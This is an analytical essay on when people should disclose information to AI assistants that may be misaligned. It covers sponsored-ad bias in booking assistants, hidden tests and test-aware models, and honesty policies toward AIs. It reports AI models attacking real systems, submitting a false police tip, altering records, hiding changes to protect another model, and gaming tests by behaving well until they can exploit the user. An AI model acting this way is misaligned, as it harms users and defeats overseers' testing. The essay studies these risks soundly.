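Suppose someone has to travel to a hospital in another city and asks an assistant to book the trip. A full account would include the dates, the kind of seat they need, their diagnosis, and that they would pay almost any fare to keep the appointment. An aligned assistant could use all this to arrange a trip worth €10 more to them than a standard one. A misaligned assistant could use it to overcharge them by €90 for a ticket. With g = 10 and h = 90, giving a full account is better than silence only if p is above 0.9.

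The person could also give just the dates and the seat. An aligned assistant can do most of its job with these, so g is 7, and a misaligned one can do much less damage, so h is 10. This partial account beats silence when p is above 10/17, or about 0.59. The full account beats the partial one when

10p − 90(1 − p) > 7p − 10(1 − p), which means p > 80/83 ≈ 0.96.

| p | Say nothing | Dates and seat only | Everything |
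|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | €0 | −€1.50 | −€40 |
| 0.70 | €0 | €1.90 | −€20 |
| 0.90 | €0 | €5.30 | €0 |
| 0.96 | €0 | €6.32 | €6 |
| 0.99 | €0 | €6.83 | €9 |

For any p between about 0.59 and 0.96, the person does best with *hedged disclosure*, which means telling the assistant less than they would if they were sure it was aligned. At p = 0.93, someone choosing only between telling it everything and telling it nothing would tell it everything, for an expected gain of €3. Hedged disclosure would raise the expected gain to €5.81.

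### The requirement without the reason

Going from the partial account to the full one adds €3 to the possible gain and €80 to the possible harm. By the same test, any single fact that adds Δg to the gain and Δh to the harm is worth telling when p is above Δh/(Δg + Δh). The facts to hold back are therefore those that would help an adversary a lot and a helper only a little.

The highest fare the person would pay is a good example. To choose between flights, an aligned assistant needs to know how much saving an hour or getting a better seat is worth to them, but it hardly needs to know their maximum fare. A dishonest seller would find that figure more useful than any other fact. The diagnosis is similar. The assistant can work from "an aisle seat and a ticket I can change", and knowing the illness behind the request would help it little.

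If the assistant discounts unusual requests, it is less likely to grant one that comes without a reason. The light sleeper got a quieter room by explaining why they wanted one. The patient, who asks for an aisle seat without giving a reason, may have to ask twice.

Which facts are worth withholding also depends on the task. If the same person asks which hospital to choose, their diagnosis may be the most useful fact they can share. If revealing it is worth €500 to them and still risks an €80 loss, they should reveal it whenever p is above 0.14.

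### When somebody else pays the assistant

An assistant can use a fact against the person without being hostile. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. The operator's standing instructions encouraged, but didn't require, the models to favour airlines that paid it a commission. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

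The customers' requests also contained hints about their jobs. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64.1 per cent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 48.6 per cent of the time to those who seemed poor. If the flights cost €100 and €190 and customers follow the advice, those who seem well off pay about €14 more per booking on average. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, differed widely. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight 83 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so 28 per cent of the time, and the customer's apparent wealth made little difference to its recommendations.

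Hiding wealth can be a mistake. When customers asked for a particular flight that nobody had sponsored and Llama 4 Maverick was prompted to reason first, it mentioned a sponsored alternative to 53 per cent of the poorer customers and 31 per cent of the richer ones. Admitting to money trouble can be risky too, since GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan in 71 per cent of the relevant tests. But a firm spending limit seems to protect people. When the models were told that the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, they recommended the more expensive one 21.4 per cent of the time.

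These models were neither fully aligned nor aiming to harm anyone. The threshold still applies if 1 − p stands for the share of decisions in which the model puts the sponsor's interest first.

Some proposed advertising systems would use what people say more directly. In *LLM-Auction* (2025), the user's question and profile and the advertisers' bids determine the answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) warns that advertisers who bid on individual queries may get access to sensitive prompts.

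Greater capability isn't necessarily a reason to tell an assistant more. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a model of how a chatbot company might combine advertising with subscriptions, notes that the capability that makes a chatbot useful can also make its advertising more valuable. If better technology doubles both g and h, the threshold doesn't change, but the person has twice as much at stake.

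A developer can also have a conflict of interest without advertising, for example if it profits when people spend longer with the assistant. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that this breaches a duty of loyalty even when no harm results, and that correcting the assistant's behaviour doesn't end the conflict. The developer still has the same interest when it makes its next decision, so the assistant's good conduct this month is only limited evidence of how it will behave next month.

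### Silence, vagueness and falsehood

The patient who wants to keep their highest fare from the assistant could be tempted to invent a lower one. They might say that they have €100 and not a cent more. Suppose this saves them €20 on average if the assistant is misaligned. If it is aligned, it rules out a direct flight that they would gladly have paid for, and they lose €30. The lie then beats silence only when

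20(1 − p) > 30p, which means p < 0.4.

Someone who trusts an assistant that little would probably do better to book the trip without it. Between 0.4 and 0.59 the person should say nothing, and above 0.59 a partial truth is better than silence or the lie. The lie may also keep doing harm, because an aligned assistant that remembers the €100 will apply it to later trips, as the traveller's assistant did with the false €4,000.

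Withholding information avoids this as long as the assistant recognises that something has been withheld. Eilat and Neeman (2023) point out that deception can arguably be judged only against what the listener expects. For example, if the person leaves the box for medical needs blank, an aligned assistant may assume they have none and book a middle seat. Models also sometimes fill in missing information, as the labelling experiment showed.

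"I'd rather not say" prevents the misunderstanding but draws attention to the subject. Suppose one traveller in ten has a relevant illness, and that 80 per cent of these people decline to discuss their health, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. By Bayes' rule,

P(ill | declines) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

so declining triples the probability that the person is ill. An aligned assistant can put this to good use. It can offer an aisle seat and a changeable ticket to anyone who declines, or ask what they need instead of why they need it. But a misaligned assistant can do the same sum and guess that this traveller can't postpone.

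Silence reveals even more when people can withhold a fact but can't fake it. *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the example of a doctor who need not display all her diplomas but faces large penalties for misrepresenting her credentials. If all healthy travellers could show a certificate with no downside, they would have every reason to, and anyone without one would look ill. What people type to a chatbot is usually easy to fake, so their silence is less revealing.

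People can make their silence even less revealing by also declining to answer when they have nothing to hide. If nine in ten ill people and nine in ten healthy people decline, a refusal leaves the probability of illness at 10 per cent. One person can do something similar over time by never discussing their health with a booking assistant, even on trips where it doesn't matter. An assistant that remembers this can infer little from another refusal.

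Vagueness is often less conspicuous. "I have to be there by the tenth" is true of someone with an appointment at nine in the morning on the tenth, and it doesn't reveal whether they could travel earlier or why they are going. Sobel and Crawford showed that people use ranges in this way when they know the listener has a small bias. Unlike a false answer, a vague one gives an aligned assistant a reason to ask for more detail if it needs it, and the person can then decide whether giving that detail is worth the risk.

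### Who else ends up with the information

An aligned assistant can't protect what its operator stores. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its business up for sale. In November, 42 state attorneys general objected to selling the platform with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes people confiding in "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if it had flagged that user.

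The Illinois Attorney General noted that Character.AI had told people it would not sell their personal information. But under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policies or delete anyone's data on request, and could resell the data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

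The company disputes this. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the winning bidder is paying over $32 million to run the platform and is receiving the data so that people can keep their accounts and chats. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, which answers part of the objection. The company also says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but that commitment protects users only if the buyer is held to it. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

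Whatever a "therapist" character's objective was, the character had no say in the sale. The person therefore has to consider another probability, r, that their records will reach someone who uses them against the person. Suppose this would do as much harm as a misaligned assistant. Then even if the assistant is certainly aligned, the patient should give the full account only when

10 − 90r > 7 − 10r, which means r < 3.75 per cent.

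If the chance is 1 per cent a year, it adds up to almost 4 per cent over four years, so how long the operator keeps the records can matter as much as the assistant's aims.

The assistant can also send information to places nobody expected. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on random webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. The site's records showed the tip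 as spam, and investigators never received it.

The model made up the tip and no user had confided anything to it, so it didn't betray a secret, and nothing suggests that it meant to harm anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) assesses the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the case shows that the harm from telling an assistant something depends partly on what the assistant can do with the information. A booking assistant that fills in forms might well enter a patient's diagnosis in a box where the airline didn't need one. The patient can reduce h by checking each form before the assistant sends it.

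The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later. A person whose assistant misuses a fact may take as long to find out, or may never find out.

### Building trust in small steps

People often test a new acquaintance with a small secret before telling them a large one. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show they are reliable only through their actions. That person can benefit from building a reputation for being useful and accurate, and sometimes from exploiting it. The untested party in Sobel's theory may be the one who supplies the information, whereas here it is the assistant, which receives the information and acts on it.

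Suppose the patient starts with p at 0.6 and tells the assistant only the dates and the seat. A misaligned assistant overcharges on half of such trips, and the patient notices whenever it does. After one fair booking, Bayes' rule gives

P(aligned | fair booking) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75

A second fair booking raises this to 0.86, a third to 0.92 and a fourth to 0.960, which is just short of the threshold for telling everything. A fifth raises it to 0.98.

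This calculation assumes that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random. An assistant that plans ahead may behave well until it learns something worth exploiting. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a second trip, and a misaligned assistant gains whatever the patient loses. If it overcharges on the first trip, it gains €10 but learns nothing more. If it behaves well and there is a second trip, it can exploit whatever the patient tells it then.

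A misaligned assistant can't always behave well on the first trip, because a fair booking would then prove nothing and the patient would never tell it everything. The assistant would be giving up an immediate €10 for an even chance of €10 later. But it can't always overcharge either. A fair booking would then prove that an assistant was aligned, so the patient would tell it everything, and a misaligned assistant would do better to book fairly and wait for an even chance of €90. In equilibrium, it behaves well on the first trip about 6 per cent of the time. A fair booking then raises p to exactly 80/83, where the patient is indifferent between the partial and full accounts, and they give the full one an eighth of the time.

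So the small disclosure exposes about 94 per cent of misaligned assistants. It works because the assistant can't be sure of another trip. If the second trip were certain, a misaligned assistant would lose nothing by waiting, and good conduct on the first trip could not persuade the patient to tell it everything. It therefore helps if the assistant doesn't know whether a bigger secret is coming.

The patient also has to notice when the assistant cheats, which can be difficult. Tang and Shin (2026) warn in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. When the models tested by Wu and colleagues brought up a sponsored flight that the customer hadn't asked about, they failed to mention the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time. Even Claude 4.5 Opus almost never mentioned it. If the patient notices only one overcharge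 in five, five apparently fair bookings raise p from 0.6 to 0.72, rather than to 0.98. The patient is better off testing the assistant on something they can check, such as a fare that the airline also publishes.

### What could raise p

A developer can run far more tests than any customer can. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to catastrophe. This is relevant to the patient but doesn't answer their question, because the report covers neither sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, nor threats in which people deliberately cause the harm. An assistant could pass every test in the report and still overcharge the patient, or its operator could sell the chats.

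The value of a test also depends on how often a misaligned assistant would pass it. Suppose the probability p that an assistant is aligned is 0.8, and an aligned assistant passes 99 times in 100. If half of misaligned assistants would also pass, a pass raises p to 0.89. If misaligned assistants usually recognise the test and behave well, so that 95 per cent of them pass, a pass raises p only to 0.81. Repeating the test may add little, because an assistant that recognised it once will probably recognise it again. Researchers can make tests harder to recognise by giving the assistant false but realistic scenarios.

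A bad result can be hard to interpret too. During security exercises in 2026, Claude models attacked real systems while at least partly believing they were in a simulation. When Anthropic assessed these incidents, it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. That seems reasonable, but it means we can learn little from these exercises about how the model would treat a patient's diagnosis.

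In other case studies, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. In at least some of these cases, the model was following a motive of its own against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model. The cases show that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how often they would happen to someone booking a flight. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on its earlier blackmail tests, which is a reason to revise p for newer models.

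An assistant's assurance that it is on the patient's side is not evidence that it is, because a misaligned assistant would say the same. Evidence about the operator has to come from elsewhere. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes independent reviews of how developers train and evaluate their assistants, with developers justifying in writing any decision to put engagement ahead of users' interests. A binding deletion date would lower r without any change to the assistant.

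### The price of caution

If the assistant is aligned, hedging only harms the person. The patient who gives just the dates and the seat gets €7 of benefit instead of €10, losing 30 per cent of what the assistant could have done for them. If they say nothing, they lose all €10. They may never notice the loss, because nobody shows them the better trip they could have had, whereas a leaked diagnosis is hard to miss.

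This is a good objection to hedging out of habit, but whether it applies to the patient depends on p. If p is 0.9, withholding the diagnosis and the fare limit costs the patient €3 in nine cases out of ten and saves €80 in the tenth, so on average it costs €2.70 and saves €8 a trip. If p is 0.99, it costs an average of €2.97 and saves only €0.80, a net loss of €2.17 a trip.

Most of the loss comes from being unable to tell an aligned assistant from a misaligned one. If the patient at 0.9 could find out for certain, they would tell an aligned assistant everything and a misaligned one nothing, and would gain €9 on average instead of €5.30. A reliable check would be worth €3.70 a trip to them. Without one, developers can still reduce the cost of caution by building assistants that work well when told only the user's requirements. If an assistant needed only the dates and the seat to find a trip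 worth €9 more than the standard one, keeping the diagnosis private would cost the patient only €1.

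## Deceiving an assistant to find out whether it is aligned

A patient who withholds facts limits what a misaligned assistant can do with them, but still doesn't know whether the assistant is misaligned. To find out, they could ask it to book a hospital trip they don't intend to take, and see whether it overcharges. This request would be a misreport, because it states preferences that the patient doesn't have but wants the assistant to treat as real. Developers routinely invent situations like this to test their models.

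### What a hidden test reveals

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models the decision to hand a task to an AI agent that may be misaligned. The agent knows whether it is aligned, but the person knows only the probability that it is. The agent can either book at a fair price, as the person wants, or overcharge. The person can't punish the agent or restrict its choices, but can test it before deciding whether to use it. The tests look like the real task but have no consequences.

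If a misaligned agent can always recognise a test, it passes and then overcharges on the real trip, so passing is no evidence that an agent is aligned. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily lowered emissions. They also describe a tester who overlooks the problem. The tester starts with even odds that a coding assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned one would write insecure code one time in a hundred, in tests and real work alike. After 1,000 clean tests, the tester puts the odds of misalignment at less than 1 in 20,000, but if a misaligned assistant would recognise the tests, the odds are still even.

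Now suppose the agent knows there will be N tests, but can't tell them from the real trip and remembers nothing from one task to the next. It then has to book fairly with the same probability, x, every time. An aligned agent always books fairly, because that is best if the trip is real and has no downside if it isn't. A misaligned agent that always overcharges fails the first test. If it never overcharges, it passes every test but must also book the real trip fairly, which Chen and colleagues assume is worse for it than not working at all.

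Its best option is to gamble. Let a real overcharge be worth R to it and a real fair booking −1. If the person uses only agents that pass every test, a misaligned agent expects

x^N × [(1 − x)R − x]

which is greatest when x = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

Suppose R is 1 and the patient initially thinks the assistant is 60 per cent likely to be aligned. As before, trusting it with everything gains them €10 if it books fairly and costs them €90 if it overcharges.

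| Tests | Chance that a misaligned assistant books fairly each time | Chance that it passes every test | Probability of alignment after a pass | Average value of then using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0.60 | −€30.00 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0.86 | −€0.71 |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 0.93 | €5.40 |
| 3 | 38% | 5% | 0.97 | €7.88 |
| 5 | 42% | 1% | 0.99 | €9.52 |

Extra tests make a misaligned assistant more careful, since any given task is more likely to be a test. But they also give the assistant more chances to fail, and Chen and colleagues prove that this second effect is always larger.

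The uncertainty also improves its behaviour on the real trip. A misaligned assistant that passes five tests still books fairly 42 per cent of the time. If R were 19, it would accept booking fairly up to 95 per cent of the time, and the patient could gain an average of €5 a trip from an assistant they knew to be misaligned. However, they would have to commit to a rule in advance. Otherwise they would use such a profitable assistant whatever the tests showed, and it would have no reason to book fairly.

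### Clues that give a test away

Real models pick up differences between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they processed both kinds of prompt. For every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell the prompts apart, scoring above 0.7 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

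Clues like these weaken a test but don't necessarily ruin it. Suppose 90 per cent of real trips look real to the assistant, but so do 30 per cent of tests. A misaligned assistant can book fairly whenever a task looks like a test and gamble on the rest. With R at 1, it has at most a 16 per cent chance of passing ten tests, compared with 0.04 per cent if there were no clues. With fifty tests, the chance is at most about 0.01 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will expose a misaligned agent as long as every clue it might see on a real task also turns up regularly in tests. If some clue appears only on real tasks, the agent can wait for it before misbehaving.

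It is less clear how much models' suspicions affect what they do. *SayDo* (2026) had models control robots and gave them hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of runs in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. Perhaps it behaved better because it thought someone was watching, but an obviously dangerous task could also prompt both suspicion and caution. In one run, a model suspected a test and considered refusing, but went ahead after deciding that this was probably what it was supposed to do in the test.

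### Taking the real world for a test

Tests can also cause the opposite mistake, where a model that has met many invented situations assumes that a real one is also invented. This may have contributed to the Claude models' attacks on real systems during the 2026 security exercises. The testers told the models that the exercises were simulations without internet access. They weren't lying, because they believed this, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

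Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the attacks mainly as operational failures by models that believed their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now thought their reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

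Anthropic showed each piece of output from the Claude Mythos 5 incident in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real only about 1 per cent of the time. It attributed 72 per cent of the output to the simulation and did not address whether the rest was real. An internal research model, which did investigate whether the internet was real, judged that 31 per cent of the evidence it gathered pointed to a real system. A separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece judged that 66 per cent did.

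Editing the transcript to look more real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. In replays of the moment when it was about to commit to uploading a malicious software package, the edits raised the share in which it said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

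A mistaken belief in a simulation can't explain all the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, because it assumed the exercise gave it permission. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated. But it found no single cause, and Mythos 5 became less likely to excuse bad behaviour in this way as its training went on. The incidents are therefore only weak evidence that invented scenarios teach models to discount the truth.

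The delegation model assumes that nothing in a test matters to the agent, so an aligned agent does the right thing even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the task is real. The Claude models' behaviour casts doubt on this assumption, because they kept trying to complete an exercise they described as simulated. Suppose completing the exercise is worth 1 to a model whether or not the target is real, and attacking a real target does harm worth 50. Going ahead then looks worthwhile whenever the model puts the chance that the target is real below 2 per cent. In one replay, Mythos 5 put this chance at 5 per cent. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent at most.

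### The case for honesty

Distrust does more damage when a message is worth acting on only if it is true. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* gives the example of a developer who offers a misaligned AI payment for evidence of its misalignment. Suppose the AI loses 1 by confessing, because the developer then withdraws it from use, and the payment is worth 10. It should accept only if it thinks the offer has more than a 10 per cent chance of being genuine. If developers make 99 false offers for every true one, and the AI can't tell them apart, it will turn down the true one too. A researcher learns something from making a false offer, but also makes the AI less likely to accept a true one from whoever makes it later.

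Redwood Research wants developers to adopt a policy on when they will be honest with AIs, so that the two can make deals instead of ending up in conflict. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) adds that an AI has good reason to be distrustful, because its developers select, in one way or another, everything it has seen.

There is also a moral objection to such tests. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI called Emma, whose developers have reason to make her believe that she has left their facility, to see whether she stays aligned. Fooling someone as sophisticated as Emma for long would require deception on a massive scale, which may wrong her if she has moral status.

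Developers reply that they can't test everything for real. It would be irresponsible to give an AI a real opportunity to cause a disaster just to see what it would do. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that it cares about being honest with the model but has to balance this against the need to test it in artificial scenarios. It hopes at least to help Claude "trust us when it counts". Redwood Research also considers experiments with invented situations too valuable to give up, so it looks for ways to protect trust while continuing them.

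### Announcing tests and keeping one honest channel

One of its suggestions is to tell AIs that some of what they see is false, without saying which parts. The AIs would then be uncertain but not deceived, and testers would keep most of the benefit of deceiving them. The delegation model supports this, because its agent already knows that tests take place. The person needs the agent to be unsure whether any given task is a test, but doesn't need it to believe anything false.

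Keeping the agent unsure is harder if it remembers earlier tasks. Suppose the patient announces that they will run between zero and nine tests before the real trip, with each number equally likely. A misaligned assistant does best to overcharge immediately, because waiting doesn't improve its chance of overcharging on the real trip and might lead it to book that trip fairly. The patient therefore exposes it nine times in ten, and the plan is worth €2.40 on average. But if the number drawn is zero, they have to trust an untested assistant with a real trip, at an expected loss of €30, so they would rather back out. Chen and colleagues prove that when the person is free to back out and the agent remembers everything, the person gains nothing from tests.

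Another compromise is to reserve a channel for honest statements. In Forethought's draft, a fictional company called MAGMA marks some statements with special tags and promises not to lie inside them. It removes the tags from users' messages, logs every authorised use and reports on compliance each quarter. The promise excludes early training data, and models that must withstand any input and have learned not to trust the tags. The company uses the tags rarely and can still invent scenarios outside them. The AI in the earlier example could then ignore 99 untagged offers and accept a tagged one.

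A tag isn't credible unless something stops liars from using it. Filters can block users from adding it, but the company could still break its promise, and an AI might suspect that the policy is part of another test. Redwood Research and Forethought both hope that advanced AIs will consider public discussion of the policy hard to fake. Redwood Research also proposes compensating AIs for harm they suffer by helping people, especially if someone deceived them. This would give AIs a reason to act as if an offer were true.

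The honest channel also limits testers, because they can no longer use false tagged offers to see how a model would respond. Redwood Research accepts that developers would have to choose, for each model, between testing it on every plausible input and being able to communicate with it credibly. It expects few models to need both.

### Would an aligned assistant object?

An assistant whose only objective is the patient's utility has good reason to want the tests. At a 60 per cent probability of alignment, the patient won't trust an untested assistant with everything, so even an aligned one can't give them the full €10 of benefit. Once the assistant has passed three tests, the patient will let it provide the full benefit.

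Anthropic's constitution defines deception as attempting to create false beliefs that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. An aligned assistant would consent to the invented trip, so by this definition the patient doesn't deceive it, but a misaligned assistant presumably wouldn't consent. The patient sends the same message to either assistant, without knowing whether the message is deceptive.

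Even an aligned assistant might object to how a person tests it. If the person pretends to need a direct flight at any price, the assistant may remember this and overspend on later trips. It would want the person to tell it the truth afterwards, but doing so could also teach a misaligned assistant what a test looks like.

An assistant with interests of its own might have further objections. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repeatedly simulating an AI and altering its memory may be unethical if AIs can have welfare, and Anthropic says its research raises questions about what sort of consent Claude can give. These objections don't apply to the assistant in the one-person proof, which optimises only the person's preferences.

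A person may still test that assistant with false requests, because they can't tell it from a misaligned one. For a patient who must trust the assistant with everything or nothing, a perfect test is worth €6 a trip when the probability of alignment is 0.6, €9 when it is 0.9 and €0.90 when it is 0.99. Once the patient is certain that the assistant is aligned, the test is worth nothing, and they have no reason to invent a trip.

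## What people do when they know a system is learning from them

The patient who invents a hospital trip knows exactly how much they gain from each report. Real people rarely know this, but they have years of practice with systems that learn from them, such as the programs that pick their next song or video. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people act differently when they are thinking about such a program.

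### Feedback to a music player

The researchers built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Half had read that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half had read that the study was about what people in general like.

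Before the second session, one group was told that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A third group was told nothing new. The player actually chose all the songs at random, so differences in the music couldn't explain differences in behaviour.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. That is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The group that was told nothing new fell in between. The instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, so people in that group weren't just following instructions when they used likes and dislikes less.

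People who expected recommendations also rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to provide more feedback, much as the person making office supplies gave up a little value to be understood. Frequent users of music services gave 4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 for occasional users.

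An honest person has more reason to press "like" when the button counts for more, so pressing it more often isn't in itself misreporting. The researchers counted the presses but had no way to check them against what people enjoyed.

Cen and colleagues also found no strong evidence that the hint about what the algorithm noticed mattered more to participants who expected recommendations. It should have if everyone was working towards better recommendations. They suggest that people already believed likes were the best way to influence such systems. Some participants may also have followed the hint with nothing to gain.

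An earlier draft of *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* reports that 60 per cent of participants strategised, meaning that they acted with future recommendations in mind, but its introduction limits this figure to those who expected recommendations. In the 2024 version, 53 per cent of all participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions, though some of them may have just been getting used to the player. About 47 per cent described strategising on the platforms they normally use, but this figure comes from asking ChatGPT to classify written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied a lot between those sessions.

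One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing similar bands. Taken literally, the thumbs-up was a misreport, but the participant would have lost nothing if someone had immediately told the player that they hated the song and loved punk. They were using the thumbs-up to teach the player. The argument that people have no reason to lie assumes they can report their preferences in full, and this participant couldn't use the button to say "this kind of music, but not this song".

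Other participants ignored songs they liked because they expected the system to respond with too many similar songs. Like the office worker who asks for 26 °C to get 24, they were correcting for how the system would respond. Several used private browsing or separate accounts, which keeps information from the system without giving it anything false.

A YouTube user came closer to lying. They liked videos they disliked, disliked videos they liked, and let videos play while they were out of the room, so that the algorithm "doesn't know exactly what I want". This person did want the system to be wrong about their preferences, because they doubted it would use accurate information in their interest and expected it to show them the same things over and over.

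### The jazz fan who skips the hits

They may have been right to doubt it, since recommendation systems are not aligned assistants and a platform can profit from keeping people watching longer than they would like. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) sets this conflict aside by assuming that the platform and its users want the same thing, but users in its model still distort their behaviour.

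In the model's opening stage, the platform shows people a bit of everything. It then settles on one type of content for each person. A naive platform assumes that what people choose in the opening stage is what they enjoy. Suppose 60 per cent of a music service's listeners are pop fans and 40 per cent are jazz fans, and both groups enjoy nine in ten of the current hits. If everyone plays what they enjoy, the probability that someone who plays a hit is a jazz fan stays at 40 per cent.

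Now suppose most jazz fans start skipping hits to make their main interest clearer, so that as a group they play only 9 in 100. The calculation becomes

P(jazz fan | plays a hit) = (0.4 × 0.09) / (0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.036 / 0.576 ≈ 0.06

When other jazz fans skip hits, a jazz fan who plays even one looks almost certain to be a pop fan. The remaining jazz fans therefore have a reason to skip hits too, even those they would love to hear. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two kinds of user, each member of a group that distorts its behaviour would do at least as well if the rest stopped.

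The jazz fan isn't lying, because they want the service to learn something true, but the service also learns, falsely, that jazz fans dislike hits. Two premises of the one-person proof don't hold here. The service doesn't interpret signals as people intend them, and the listener has to give up a song to send each signal. Someone who could type "mostly jazz, with some hits" would have no need to skip anything. Without that option, the platform could promise to ignore plays of songs that nearly everyone likes. Haupt and colleagues compare this to an automatic private mode, and it works only if people believe the promise.

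They also surveyed 100 American TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023. About 60 said they did things to shape their feeds. One made sure to watch videos in the "correct" category to the end, even when they weren't interested. When the researchers asked what a private mode would change, 28 people said they would watch different things. Ten of them were guarding their reputations and wanted to watch content they now avoid being associated with, such as embarrassing videos. The other 18 were managing their future recommendations and wanted to explore, or to watch things without filling up their feeds. The sample is small and older than TikTok's usual audience, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

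Platforms that notice this behaviour may look for signals that people control less carefully. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) warns that this can backfire. If a platform stops relying on likes and starts measuring how fast people scroll, people will learn to scroll strategically. The paper shows that strategic users can help a platform in the short term, when interests are sufficiently aligned, by giving it cues it would otherwise miss. But the data then depend on the algorithm running at the time, and may mislead a platform training a different one. The paper's solution is an algorithm that gives users no reason to strategise and guarantees them a certain benefit, a condition adapted partly from incentive compatibility.

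*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) considers people who misreport their preferences to help others. It models a recommender that explores too little to learn what a minority of users like, so it shows them popular items they don't want. Users in the majority can help by rating the minority's favourites higher than they themselves like them. The paper gives conditions under which this benefits some people without making anyone worse off. The one-person proof doesn't rule out such misreports, because this recommender learns about each user from everyone else's ratings.

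### What patients keep from clinicians

A clinician is a closer parallel to the assistant in the proof, since a clinician's job is to serve the patient and missing information can make them do it badly. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked 4,510 American adults in two online surveys whether they had withheld any of seven types of information from a clinician. Most had withheld at least one type.

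The information was mostly mundane. It included smoking, failing to take medicine as prescribed and not understanding instructions, according to *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, a later analysis from the same project. The researchers recruited the first group from an online work platform in March 2015 and added a second because the first was rather young. Neither group was a random sample, so the surveys are better evidence of why patients stay silent than of exactly how many do.

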